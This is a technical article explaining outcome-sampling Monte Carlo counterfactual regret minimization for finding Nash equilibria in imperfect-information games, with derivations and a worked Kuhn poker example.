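# Outcome-sampling Monte Carlo CFR: learning Nash equilibria from sampled episodes without a game model

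## Imperfect-information games and counterfactual regret minimization (to 2007)

Outcome-sampling Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimization is an algorithm for finding near-optimal strategies in two-player games with hidden information, such as poker. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues introduced it in 2009 in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*. It is a variant of an older method, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which improves a pair of strategies by repeatedly going through every possible course of the game. Outcome sampling plays the game once per step and updates the strategies from that single play, which takes less computation per step but makes the updates noisier. Most later work on the method tries to reduce this noise. This section describes CFR, starting with the game theory definitions it needs.

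### Histories, information sets and equilibrium

Game theorists represent an imperfect-information game as a tree. A history $h$ is the sequence of all moves so far, including chance moves, such as the deal of the cards, and moves that one player cannot see. A finished history $z$ gives each player $i$ a payoff $u_i(z)$, and in a two-player zero-sum game $u_1(z) = -u_2(z)$. An episode is one complete play of the game.

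The player to move observes only an information set $I$, which contains all the histories that the player cannot tell apart. The same actions $A(I)$ must therefore be available at every history in $I$, and the player must choose among them with the same probabilities at each one. The theory also assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done.

A strategy $\sigma_i$ assigns a probability to every action at every information set of player $i$, and $\sigma$ without a subscript stands for the pair of strategies. The reach probability $\pi^\sigma(h)$ is the chance of arriving at $h$ when both players follow $\sigma$. It is a product of move probabilities, so it splits into two factors,

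$$\pi^\sigma(h) = \pi_i^\sigma(h)\,\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h),$$

where the first collects player $i$'s own moves and the second collects the moves of the opponent and of chance. A great deal hangs on this split later.

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* illustrates these ideas with a deck of three cards, now usually called Jack, Queen and King. Each player antes one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player passes or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching the chip or folds and loses the ante. After a pass, the second player may also pass, or may bet, in which case the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip from the other if both passed, or two after a bet and a call. Six deals and five betting sequences make thirty possible plays. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction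 to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, count twelve information sets, six for each player. One of them, "I hold the Queen and my opponent has bet", contains two histories, one where the opponent has the Jack and one where the opponent has the King.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In two-player zero-sum games it comes with an attractive guarantee, which Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, takes as the main reason for wanting one: a player who follows an equilibrium and takes both seats in turn cannot lose on average against anybody. Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from this ideal. Write $b_1(\sigma_2)$ for the most that player 1 can earn on average against $\sigma_2$, and $b_2(\sigma_1)$ likewise. Then, in the convention of Lanctot and colleagues,

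$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = b_1(\sigma_2) + b_2(\sigma_1),$$

which is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Take two Kuhn poker players who settle every decision by flipping a fair coin. A best-responding first player earns 1/2 chip per hand against such an opponent, a best-responding second player earns 5/12, and so the exploitability of the coin-flippers is 11/12 of a chip.

Kuhn worked out all the equilibria by hand. In equilibrium, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand and has a family of optimal strategies. The first player bets the Jack with some probability $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3, bets the King with probability $3\alpha$, and always passes at first with the Queen, then calls a bet with probability $\alpha + 1/3$. The second player has only one optimal strategy, which is to bet the Jack a third of the time after a pass and call with the Queen a third of the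 time after a bet. The Jack never wins a showdown, so betting it is a pure bluff, and the second player must sometimes do this to play optimally.

### Why such a game cannot be solved position by position

The best move in chess depends only on the current position and what can follow from it, so a player can in principle find it by working backwards from the final positions. This method fails when cards are hidden, as when a player holds the Queen and faces a bet.

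A player who holds the Queen and faces a bet can call, which wins 2 chips if the bettor has the Jack and loses 2 if the bettor has the King, or fold, which loses 1. If $q$ is the probability that the bettor has the Jack, calling is worth $2q - 2(1-q) = 4q - 2$, which beats folding when $q$ is above 1/4. The value of $q$ depends on how often the first player bets with each card, so it can't be determined from the part of the game tree after the bet. If the first player bets the King exactly three times as often as the Jack, then $q = 1/4$ and the player with the Queen is indifferent, which is where Kuhn's ratio of three to one comes from. If the first player bluffs more often than that, the player with the Queen should always call, and if less often, always fold. The value of a move therefore depends on how often the opponent reaches that point with each hand.

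Even when a player knows how the opponent reaches a point in the game, the right play there may also depend on branches that the game never entered. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show this with a coin game. Player 1 sees how a fair coin lands and chooses to sell it or to play. Selling is worth 0.5 if the coin shows heads and −0.5 if it shows tails. If player 1 plays, player 2 guesses the side, and player 1 loses 1 on a correct guess and wins 1 on a wrong one. Player 2's optimal strategy is to guess heads with probability 1/4 and tails with probability 3/4, which holds player 1 to an average of zero. Guessing each side half the time, as the symmetry of the guessing part alone would suggest, lets player 1 average 0.25 by selling heads and playing tails. If the two selling prices are swapped, the optimal probability of guessing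 heads becomes 3/4, although the guessing part is unchanged.

The definition of a subgame in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) reflects the fact that the tree below a single history splits information sets. For any history in that tree, there is generally another outside it that the player cannot distinguish from it. A solution method must therefore either treat the game as a whole or divide it in a way that accounts for these links.

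### Regret, and how it leads to equilibrium

Regret offers such a way. Suppose two players meet for $T$ rounds, with strategies $\sigma^1, \dots, \sigma^T$. Player $i$'s average regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned per round, against the same opponent play:

$$R_i^T = \frac{1}{T}\max_{\sigma_i^*}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(u_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^t) - u_i(\sigma^t)\Big).$$

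Regret matching reduces regret when there is a single decision to make. It plays each action with probability proportional to its accumulated positive regret, or plays uniformly at random if no action has any. Hart and Mas-Colell introduced the rule in this form in 2000. Neller and Lanctot illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors for one dollar a game. You play rock and your opponent plays paper, so you lose 1. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next game you play rock with probability 0, paper with 1/3 and scissors with 2/3. Suppose you play scissors and the opponent plays rock. Rock would have done better by 1 and paper by 2, so the totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next mixture is 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

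Schmid points out that a rule must randomize to guarantee vanishing average regret, because an adversary can predict any rule that picks a single action for certain each round. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, regret matching has total regret of at most $\sqrt{|A|\,T}$ after $T$ rounds, whatever the opponent does, so its average regret shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

What has this to do with equilibrium? Let both players keep their regret low while playing each other, and let $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_2$ be their average strategies over all rounds. Let $\bar u$ be player 1's average payoff. A fixed strategy earns as much per round against player 2's whole sequence of strategies as it earns against the average of that sequence, so the best one earns $b_1(\bar\sigma_2)$. This means $R_1^T = b_1(\bar\sigma_2) - \bar u$. Player 2's average payoff is $-\bar u$, so $R_2^T = b_2(\bar\sigma_1)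 + \bar u$. Add the two and $\bar u$ cancels:

$$R_1^T + R_2^T = b_1(\bar\sigma_2) + b_2(\bar\sigma_1).$$

The right-hand side is the exploitability of the average strategies. If both regrets are below $\kappa$, exploitability is below $2\kappa$. The cancellation requires the zero-sum property, so the argument fails for general games.

The argument also applies only to average strategies. The current strategies may cycle forever, a point Neller and Lanctot call the most misunderstood thing about CFR. Averaging best replies can also fail, because best replies alone do not keep regret low. Schmid gives a two-by-two game in which the players take turns switching to the best reply against each other. Each player's average strategy plays its two actions equally often, but the equilibrium mixture is 2/3 and 1/3, and an opponent can win half a unit per game against the row player's average.

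### Counterfactual regret minimization

Regret matching handles a single decision. One could turn a whole game into a single decision by listing every complete plan of play, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced a way to run regret matching separately at each information set and still control the regret of the whole strategy.

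Their device is the counterfactual value. For player $i$ at information set $I$, in the notation of Lanctot and colleagues, it is

$$v_i(\sigma, I) = \sum_{z \in Z_I} \Big(\pi^\sigma(z[I], z)\,u_i(z)\Big) \times \pi_{-i}^\sigma(z[I]).$$

Here $Z_I$ contains the finished histories that pass through $I$, $z[I]$ is the point at which $z$ passes through it, and $\pi^\sigma(z[I], z)$ is the probability of getting from there to $z$. The formula is an expected payoff weighted by the probability that the opponent and chance lead to $I$. It leaves out player $i$'s own probability of going there, as if $i$ had been trying to reach $I$, which is why the value is called "counterfactual". Weighting by the opponent's moves solves the problem of the Queen, because hands with which the opponent rarely bets count for little.

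The regret for an action $a$ at $I$ compares always taking $a$ there with following the current strategy, averaged over iterations:

$$R_i^T(I, a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(v_i(\sigma^t_{I \to a}, I) - v_i(\sigma^t, I)\Big).$$

With $R_i^T(I)$ for the largest of these over the actions at $I$, the central theorem reads

$$R_i^T \;\le\; \sum_{I} \max\big(R_i^T(I),\, 0\big).$$

The sum runs over player $i$'s information sets. The bound holds because the overall regret is the total that the best alternative strategy gains across these information sets. The gain at $I$ is a weighted average of the regrets $R_i^T(I,a)$, multiplied by the probability that this strategy's own actions lead to $I$. That probability is at most 1, so the gain is at most the positive part of $R_i^T(I)$. Driving the regret at every information set towards zero therefore drives the overall regret towards zero.

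With regret matching at every information set, Zinkevich and colleagues obtain

$$R_i^T \le \frac{\Delta_i\,|\mathcal{I}_i|\,\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the range of payoffs, $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ the number of player $i$'s information sets and $|A_i|$ the largest number of actions at any of them. For Kuhn poker this comes to about $34/\sqrt{T}$ chips, so a guaranteed regret of 0.01 takes more than eleven million iterations. That is a worst-case figure, and Lanctot and colleagues tightened the bound in 2009.

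One iteration of CFR goes like this. The program walks the whole tree from the root, carrying the reach probabilities of both players and of chance down with it. At each finished history it looks up the payoff, and on the way back it adds up the counterfactual values of every action at every information set. It adds the resulting regrets to a table, and regret matching on the table gives the next strategies. It also updates the average strategy,

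$$\bar\sigma_i^T(a \mid I) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \omega_t\,\sigma_i^t(a \mid I), \qquad \omega_t = \frac{\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)}{\pi_i^{\sigma^1}(I) + \dots + \pi_i^{\sigma^T}(I)},$$

and this is the output. The weights $\omega_t$ are proportional to the player's own reach probabilities this time. A strategy that never goes to $I$ should have no say in how the average behaves there.

In the first iteration of CFR on Kuhn poker, both players choose each action with probability 1/2. When the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet, each of the two possible histories has weight 1/12, the 1/6 chance of the deal times the 1/2 chance of the bet. Calling is worth $2/12 - 2/12 = 0$, folding $-1/12 - 1/12 = -1/6$, and the current strategy −1/12. Calling therefore has a regret of +1/12 and folding −1/12, so in the second iteration the second player always calls with the Queen. When the first player holds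 the Jack, the opponent folds to a bet half the time in the first iteration, which gives betting a regret of +1/8 and passing −1/8. In the second iteration the first player therefore always bets with the Jack, but the second player now calls every bet with the Queen or King. The bluff loses 2 chips where passing would have lost 1, which adds 1/3 to the regret for passing. The totals are now 3/24 for betting and 5/24 for passing, so in the third iteration the first player bets the Jack with probability 3/8. The average over the three iterations is 0.625, still nearly twice the highest rate that any equilibrium allows. Such overshooting is typical, which is why CFR uses the average strategy.

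### Why the full walk is impractical

Traversing the whole game tree takes almost no time in Kuhn poker. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bets have a fixed size, has about $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ game states, according to Zinkevich and colleagues. A program that visited a billion of them per second would need 29 years for one iteration. The no-limit version has $10^{161}$ decision points, according to Brown and Sandholm, which is too many to visit at any realistic speed. The programs that beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em needed a precomputed strategy for the whole game, and *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* explains that the tree is too large for even a moderate number of traversals.

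For their poker experiments, Zinkevich and colleagues first shrank the game to $1.65 \times 10^{12}$ states by merging similar hands. In each iteration, they then drew the cards at random and walked only the 18,496 states that the betting could reach with those cards, rather than the full game tree. Two billion iterations took under 14 days on four processors. An opponent inside the shrunken game could win at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand on average against the resulting strategy, while a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. Nobody could then compute how much an opponent in real hold'em might have won against the same strategy.

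CFR+, a faster variant of the algorithm that still walks the full tree, solved limit hold'em to a close approximation in 2015, as Schmid recounts. Drawing the cards at random helps mainly in games whose size comes from chance, as Lanctot and colleagues point out. Whatever the size of the game, CFR also needs to know the opponent's strategy, so it cannot learn just by playing against someone.

### Four levels of access

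Algorithms differ a good deal in how much they may know about the game, and comparisons between them mean little unless they account for this. The methods relevant here fall into four levels of knowledge. Suppose that in one hand of Kuhn poker the second player holds the Queen, faces a bet, folds and loses a chip.

CFR requires access to the full game tree. The learner has the rules, the chance probabilities and both strategies, so it can compute the value of every action at every information set. This hand is one of thirty it will evaluate.

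A perfect simulator lets a learner return to any history and replay from there with different moves. The learner does not have to visit every history, but it can go back to a bet, call this time, and see what happens with the same cards. External sampling needs such a simulator because it samples the moves of the opponent and of chance but tries every move of the player whose strategy it is updating. Deep CFR, which replaces CFR's tables with neural networks, works the same way. Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020), in *DREAM*, observe that earlier neural forms of CFR performed well only with a perfect simulator, because trying several actions at one decision reduces noise.

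Often the learner cannot rewind the game, and it gets whole episodes with one move at each decision. It may still have hidden-state access, meaning it sees both players' private information during training, but never during play. In the example, the learner finds out after the fold that the bettor had the Jack, and can use this to judge how good the position was. The algorithm of Steinberger and colleagues is of this type. They call it model-free because it uses no simulator, but one of its networks takes both players' information as input.

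Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only its own observations, moves and payoff, like a person at a card table. For example, it may see that it held the Queen, faced a bet, folded and lost 1, but it is never told whether folding was a mistake. Outcome sampling can still work because, as Lanctot and colleagues show, its update depends on the opponent's strategy only through samples of play.

### Importance weighting

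Anyone who learns from episodes must account for some moves coming up more often than others. For example, when the second player holds the King and faces a bet, calling earns 2 and folding earns −1, whatever the opponent holds. A program with a simulator can try both actions and get both values exactly. Now suppose the program can try only one action per episode, and it calls with probability 0.9 and folds with probability 0.1.

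Consider a program that calls with probability 0.9, for a payoff of 2, and folds with probability 0.1, for a payoff of −1. If it records the payoff for the action it takes and zero for the other, its records will average 1.8 for calling and −0.1 for folding over many episodes. These estimates are biased, and folding looks only a tenth as bad as it is. Importance weighting corrects the bias by dividing each payoff by the probability of sampling that action. The program then records $2/0.9 \approx 2.22$ for calling when it calls and $-1/0.1 = -10$ for folding when it folds, with zero for the other action as before. The averages are now the true values, $0.9 \times (2/0.9) = 2$ and $0.1 \times (-10) = -1$.

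But no single record is close to folding's true value of −1. It is 0 nine times out of ten and −10 the tenth time. The variance, the average squared distance of an estimate from its mean, is 9 for folding and about 0.44 for calling. In general, the estimate for an action with payoff $u$ and sampling probability $q$ has variance $u^2(1/q - 1)$, so an action with payoff −1 that the program tries once in a hundred episodes would have a variance of 99. Estimating the value of folding to within about 0.1 takes some 900 episodes, whereas the simulator needs one.

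In this example, the program could simply average the payoffs it saw when it folded, because the payoff never changes. But in self-play the opponent's strategy changes from one iteration to the next, and CFR adds up regrets over all iterations, including those in which the program did not try the action. The weights make the occasional recorded values large enough to compensate for the missing ones.

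The probability of sampling an episode is the product of the probabilities of its moves. An episode of ten moves, each with probability 1/2, has probability 1/1024, so its payoff is weighted by 1024.

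## Outcome sampling: learning from one episode at a time (2009)

The fold in the last example needed only one importance weight because it involved a single decision. In a whole game, the learner must correct for every move on the way to the payoff, and CFR needs a counterfactual value at each information set along the way. Lanctot and colleagues asked how much of the game tree a CFR iteration can skip while its regrets stay correct on average, which led them to a family of algorithms called Monte Carlo CFR. Outcome sampling skips more of the tree than any other algorithm in the family.

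### Blocks of finished histories

A Monte Carlo CFR algorithm starts from a collection of blocks $Q_1, \dots, Q_r$. Each block is a set of finished histories, and together the blocks must cover all of them. On every iteration the program draws one block, choosing $Q_j$ with probability $q_j > 0$, and ignores every finished history outside it. The probability that a particular finished history $z$ gets looked at is

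$$q(z) = \sum_{j:\, z \in Q_j} q_j.$$

The sum is there because blocks may overlap, as Lanctot points out in *Monte Carlo Sampling and Regret Minimization for Equilibrium Computation and Decision-Making* (2013). Each finished history $z$ that passes through an information set $I$ contributes one term to the counterfactual value $v_i(\sigma, I)$. Call this term $g_I(z)$. It is the payoff times two probabilities, that the opponent and chance lead to $I$ and that play goes on from there to $z$. When the program has drawn block $j$, the sampled counterfactual value of $I$ is

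$$\tilde v_i(\sigma, I \mid j) = \sum_{z \in Z_I \cap Q_j} \frac{g_I(z)}{q(z)}.$$

This is the ordinary counterfactual value, except that the sum covers only the histories in the block and each term is multiplied by the importance weight $1/q(z)$. If no history in the block passes through $I$, the sampled value is zero.

The proof that this is right on average takes three lines. Average over the blocks:

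$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde v_i(\sigma, I \mid j)\big] = \sum_j q_j \sum_{z \in Z_I \cap Q_j} \frac{g_I(z)}{q(z)}.$$

Now collect the terms that belong to the same $z$. It turns up once for every block that contains it, so the factor in front of it is

$$\frac{\sum_{j:\, z \in Q_j} q_j}{q(z)} = 1,$$

by the definition of $q(z)$. What remains is the sum over all of $Z_I$ without any weights, which is $v_i(\sigma, I)$. The argument never uses the shape of the blocks. It only needs $q(z)$ to be positive for every history that could contribute.

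The same holds for the strategy $\sigma_{I \to a}$ that always takes action $a$ at $I$. The sampled regret $\tilde r(I,a) = \tilde v_i(\sigma_{I\to a}, I) - \tilde v_i(\sigma, I)$ therefore equals the true regret on average, so the program can add it to the regret table in place of the true regret that CFR uses.

The sampled regrets are correct on average for the program's current strategies, but those strategies soon differ from the ones full CFR would have played, because regret matching turns noisy regret totals into different mixtures. Showing that the process still ends up near an equilibrium therefore takes a separate proof, which bounds how far the sampled totals can drift from the true ones.

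### Four algorithms from one formula

Full CFR is the special case with a single block, which contains every finished history and is sampled with probability 1. In Kuhn poker, that block contains all thirty finished histories.

Chance sampling, which Zinkevich and colleagues used for hold'em, puts two histories in the same block if chance made the same moves in both. Kuhn poker then has six blocks of five histories, one block per deal. Each block is sampled with probability 1/6, which cancels the 1/6 for the deal inside $\pi_{-i}^\sigma$, so the program can leave out both factors.

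External sampling has one block for every deterministic plan that the opponent and chance could follow. When the first player is updated in Kuhn poker, the parts of a plan that matter are the deal, the second player's answer to a bet and the second player's answer to a pass. That makes $6 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ blocks of two or three histories each, and the blocks overlap. For example, the history "King against Queen, bet, call" lies in two blocks, one in which the second player would have bet after a pass and one in which the second player would have passed. If the second player flips a fair coin for every decision, each block has probability 1/24, so $q(z) = 1/12$ for this history. This equals the probability of the deal times the probability of the call, $1/6 \times 1/2$, because external sampling always has $q(z) = \pi_{-i}^\sigma(z)$.

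In practice, the program doesn't write out the plans. It samples the moves of the opponent and chance as it reaches their decisions in the tree. In games with hidden moves, it must remember these samples, because it can reach the same opponent information set at several histories, and the opponent must choose the same move at all of them.

In outcome sampling, every block holds exactly one finished history, so drawing a block is the same as playing one episode. Kuhn poker has thirty such blocks.

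Schmid notes that smaller blocks make iterations faster but values noisier. In a game where the two players make about equally many decisions, external sampling visits roughly the square root of the number of histories in the tree per iteration. An outcome sampling iteration takes time proportional to the length of one episode, regardless of how many branches the game has.

### One episode, forwards and backwards

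Drawing a single finished history requires a rule for drawing it, and this is the sampling strategy $\xi$. It makes $q(z)$ equal to $\pi^\xi(z)$, the probability of the episode under $\xi$. Any $\xi$ that gives every action a positive probability will do. The usual choice mixes the current strategy with uniformly random moves, and Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, still write it this way:

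$$\xi_i(a \mid I) = \frac{\epsilon}{|A(I)|} + (1-\epsilon)\,\sigma_i(a \mid I), \qquad \xi_{-i} = \sigma_{-i}.$$

The program is updating the regrets of player $i$. Only this player explores, at rate $\epsilon$, while the opponent plays its current strategy.

An update of player $i$ goes as follows.

1. The program plays one episode. At each information set it works out the current mixture from the regret table by regret matching, then draws player $i$'s move from $\xi_i$ and the opponent's from $\sigma_{-i}$. Chance moves as it always does.
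2. On the way down it carries along three products: player $i$'s reach probability $\pi_i^\sigma(h)$, the factor $\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)$ for the opponent and chance, and the sampling probability $\pi^\xi(h)$.
3. At the end it reads off the payoff $u_i(z)$ and goes back up the same path, building up the tail probability $\pi^\sigma(h, z)$, the chance that the current strategies would have finished the episode in the same way from $h$.
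4. At each of player $i$'s information sets on the path it adds a sampled regret to the table for every action, including the ones it did not take.

The regrets in the last step follow from the sampled counterfactual value. Let $a'$ be the action that the episode took at $I$. Only one history is in the block, so the sum has one term. If the player had always taken $a'$, the tail would start after $a'$. If the player had always taken something else, this episode could not have happened, and the sampled value is zero. Define

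$$w_I = \frac{\pi^\sigma(z[I]a', z)\;\pi_{-i}^\sigma(z[I])}{\pi^\xi(z)}\;u_i(z).$$

This is the sampled value of always taking $a'$. The current strategy takes $a'$ with probability $\sigma_i(a' \mid I)$, so its own sampled value is $w_I\,\sigma_i(a' \mid I)$, and

$$\tilde r(I, a') = w_I\,\big(1 - \sigma_i(a' \mid I)\big), \qquad \tilde r(I, a) = -\,w_I\,\sigma_i(a' \mid I) \;\text{ for every other } a.$$

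The 2009 conference paper has two errors that would carry over into code written from it. Its formula for the actions not taken uses the probability of the wrong action, and the simplified weight discussed below starts the tail one move too early. Lanctot and colleagues give the correct regrets in the appendix of their longer technical report and recommend that form for implementation.

When an episode ends in a win, the update raises the regret for the action taken and lowers it for all the others. After a loss it does the opposite, raising the regret for the other actions even though the program has learned nothing about them. Individual updates are therefore often wrong, but they are correct on average.

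### How the opponent's probabilities drop out

The program can compute the weight $w_I$ without the opponent's strategy or the chance probabilities, which a player at a card table would not know. It multiplies and divides by the same probabilities, so they cancel.

Look at the numerator first. The factor $\pi_{-i}^\sigma(z[I])$ holds the moves of the opponent and chance before $I$, and the tail $\pi^\sigma(z[I]a', z)$ holds their moves after it, along with player $i$'s own later moves. The move between the two, $a'$, belongs to player $i$. So the numerator contains every move that the opponent and chance made in the episode, each exactly once, and their product is $\pi_{-i}^\sigma(z)$. The denominator splits in the same way into $\pi_i^\xi(z)\,\pi_{-i}^\xi(z)$. If the opponent plays its current strategy during sampling, then $\pi_{-i}^\xi(z) = \pi_{-i}^\sigma(z)$. Chance has no other way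 to play. The two factors cancel, leaving

$$w_I = \frac{u_i(z)\;\pi_i^\sigma(z[I]a', z)}{\pi_i^\xi(z)}.$$

Player $i$ can compute the whole update in this expression using only its own payoff, the probabilities its strategy gives to its later moves, and the probabilities with which it sampled its own moves. Outcome sampling is therefore usable under bandit feedback, which is why Xu and colleagues describe it as the model-free member of the family.

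The probabilities of the player's own moves cancel only in part. If player $i$ does not explore, so that $\xi_i = \sigma_i$, the probabilities of the moves after $a'$ cancel too, and the weight becomes $u_i(z) / \pi_i^\sigma(z[I]a')$, the payoff divided by the probability of all the player's own moves up to and including $a'$. The counterfactual value treats the player as having tried to reach $I$, so an estimate from real episodes has to make up for the times the player did not go there.

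Lanctot and colleagues suggest that outcome sampling could also be used outside self-play, against a real opponent whose strategy is unknown. The player would stay close to its current strategy and explore a little. It has to balance the two because exploring loses money, but exploring too little makes the weights very large. They note that the player's average regret can then be bounded if it knows the number of games in advance. They compare the idea to Exp3, a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among slot machines whose payoffs an adversary controls.

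The cancellation depends on the opponent not exploring. One episode passes through the information sets of both players, so it can be used to update both. In this parallel form, however, both players have to explore, so their sampling strategies no longer match their current ones and the ratio $\pi_{-i}^\sigma(z)/\pi_{-i}^\xi(z)$ stays in the weight. Each player's update then requires the other's probabilities again. The alternating form keeps the cancellation by playing a separate episode for each player. This takes two episodes per iteration, but in two small games Lanctot found it no slower than the parallel form for the same amount of computation, and steadier at high exploration rates.

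### What external sampling needs instead

It would be natural to suppose that external sampling fails to learn from mere play because its formula contains the opponent's probabilities. It does not contain them. Since $q(z) = \pi_{-i}^\sigma(z)$ there, they cancel just as well, and the sampled regret is

$$\tilde r(I, a) = \sum_{z \in Q \cap Z_I} u_i(z)\,\big(\pi_i^\sigma(z[I]a, z) - \pi_i^\sigma(z[I], z)\big),$$

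with only player $i$'s own probabilities in it.

One episode is not enough to compute the sum, which runs over several finished histories that share the same cards and the same plan for the opponent. An episode gives only one of these histories, so external sampling needs a perfect simulator.

External sampling remains a common choice when a simulator is available. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) builds on it and changes only the rule for drawing the sampled branch.

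### Keeping the average strategy

CFR outputs the average strategy. Full CFR keeps this average as a running total, which it updates at every information set on every iteration. Outcome sampling visits only a few information sets per episode, so an information set deep in a large game may go unvisited for millions of iterations. The average must still account for those iterations.

The technical report by Lanctot and colleagues uses optimistic averaging in its pseudocode. Each information set has a counter $c_I$ that records the iteration of its last visit. On a visit at iteration $t$, the program adds

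$$(t - c_I)\;\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)\;\sigma_i^t(a \mid I)$$

to the total, as if the player had played the present strategy in all the iterations since. This is half right. The mixture at $I$ itself has not changed in the meantime, because only a visit changes the regrets there. The probability of getting to $I$ may have changed many times, because other episodes have altered the player's earlier moves.

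Suppose the information set "I have the King, I passed, and my opponent bet" was last visited at iteration 10. From iteration 11 to 99 the first player never passes with the King, and at iteration 100 passes with probability 1/2. A visit at iteration 100 then adds 90 times 1/2, or 45, to the weight of the current mixed strategy, when the correct amount is 1/2. According to the report, the result is not technically a correct average, but the method performs well in experiments.

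Stochastically weighted averaging treats the average as one more quantity to estimate by importance weighting. When an episode passes through a history $h$ in $I$, the program adds

$$\frac{\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(h)\;\sigma_i^t(a \mid I)}{\pi^{\xi^t}(h)}$$

to the total. Rare visits count for more, and over many iterations this comes out right. (An information set with five histories receives five times the correct amount on average, one share for each history, but the factor is the same for all actions and all iterations and disappears when the program normalizes the totals.) The price is again variance. A visit that had one chance in a million arrives with a weight of a million, and whatever mixture the player happened to have at that moment can swamp the rest of the record for a long time.

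Lanctot updates a player's average strategy in the episodes where the opponent explores. In the other episodes, the opponent does not explore and may have no chance of making the moves that lead to $I$, so the average would leave those iterations out without any warning. When the opponent explores, every history that the player's own strategy allows has a positive probability, so this omission does not occur.

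There is also an exact method, which Lanctot calls lazy-weighted averaging and the technical report sketches in a sentence. Each action at each information set has an extra number that adds up the player's reach probabilities for the iterations in which no episode took that action. When an episode does take it, the program passes the accumulated amount down to the next information set. The tables otherwise hold two numbers per action, a regret total and a strategy total, so the third can increase memory use by 50 percent. Both this method and optimistic averaging also need a final pass over the information sets to bring the stale ones up to date.

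In Lanctot's tests on a one-die version of the bidding game Bluff and a six-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, stochastic weighting converged slightly faster than optimistic averaging in both games. It also beat the exact method, which came last in Goofspiel. Lanctot tentatively suggests that because the early strategies are poor, a method that exaggerates the weight of recent ones may do better than the true average. The evidence is thin, with two small games and five runs per setting. Lanctot reports that members of the poker research group at Alberta had also seen stochastic weighting beat optimistic averaging over billions of iterations in simplified versions of hold'em, though with external sampling.

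### A hand of Kuhn poker

This numerical example uses the first iteration, when every regret is zero, so both players choose each action with probability 1/2. Exploration doesn't change these uniform strategies, so the sampling strategy is uniform too. Player 1 has the King and player 2 the Queen. Player 1 bets, player 2 calls, and player 1 wins 2 chips.

The information set $I$ is "I have the King and it is my first move". The deal has probability 1/6 and each of the two moves 1/2, so the probability of the episode is 1/24. The opponent and chance contribute $1/6 \times 1/2 = 1/12$ of this, and player 1 makes no further move after the bet. The weight is

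$$w_I = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{12}}{\tfrac{1}{24}} = 4.$$

The short formula gives the same number with less work, because it needs only the payoff and player 1's probability of betting: $2 / \tfrac12 = 4$. The sampled regrets are

$$\tilde r(I, \text{bet}) = 4 \times \big(1 - \tfrac12\big) = +2, \qquad \tilde r(I, \text{pass}) = -4 \times \tfrac12 = -2.$$

(Poker players call the pass a check.)

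The true value of a bet with the King is 1.5, the average of the 2 it earns if player 2 calls and the 1 it earns if player 2 folds. A pass earns 1 if player 2 also passes. If player 2 bets, player 1 calls and wins 2 or folds and loses 1, half the time each, which averages 0.5. So a pass is worth 0.75. Player 1 gets the King in a third of all deals, so the counterfactual values are a third of these, 0.5 for betting and 0.25 for passing. The current strategy is worth 0.375, which makes the true regrets +0.125 for betting and −0.125 for passing. The regrets estimated from the episode have the right signs, but their size is off by a factor of sixteen.

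Schmid gives a recursive way to do the same calculation, which shows where the weight comes from. It starts with the payoff of 2 at the end of the episode and works back up. At each decision, it divides the value by the probability of sampling the action taken, gives the other actions zero, and averages the results using the current strategy's probabilities. At player 2's decision, the call gets $2 / \tfrac12 = 4$ and the fold gets 0, so the average is 2 again. Player 2's probability cancels because the value is divided by it and then multiplied by it in the average. At player 1's decision, the bet gets $2/\tfrac12 = 4$ and the pass gets 0, so the average is 2 and the regrets are $4 - 2$ and $0 - 2$.

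There are few enough episodes to check whether the average over all of them is 0.125. With uniform play the formulas simplify, so the sampled regret for betting is player 1's payoff if player 1 bet, and the negative of that payoff if player 1 passed.

| Episode | Probability | Payoff to player 1 | Sampled regret for betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| King: bet, call | 1/12 | +2 | +2 |
| King: bet, fold | 1/12 | +1 | +1 |
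| King: pass, pass | 1/12 | +1 | −1 |
| King: pass, bet, call | 1/24 | +2 | −2 |
| King: pass, bet, fold | 1/24 | −1 | +1 |
| Player 1 has another card | 2/3 | any | 0 |

Multiply each regret by its probability and add:

$$\frac{2 + 1 - 1}{12} + \frac{-2 + 1}{24} = \frac{4}{24} - \frac{1}{24} = \frac{3}{24} = 0.125.$$

The mean of the squares is $\tfrac{4+1+1}{12} + \tfrac{4+1}{24} = \tfrac{17}{24} \approx 0.708$. Subtracting the square of the mean, about 0.016, leaves a variance of about 0.69, or a standard deviation of 0.83 around a true value of 0.125. If the strategies stayed fixed, averaging about 44 episodes would reduce the typical error to the size of the regret, and averaging about 4,400 would reduce it to a tenth of that.

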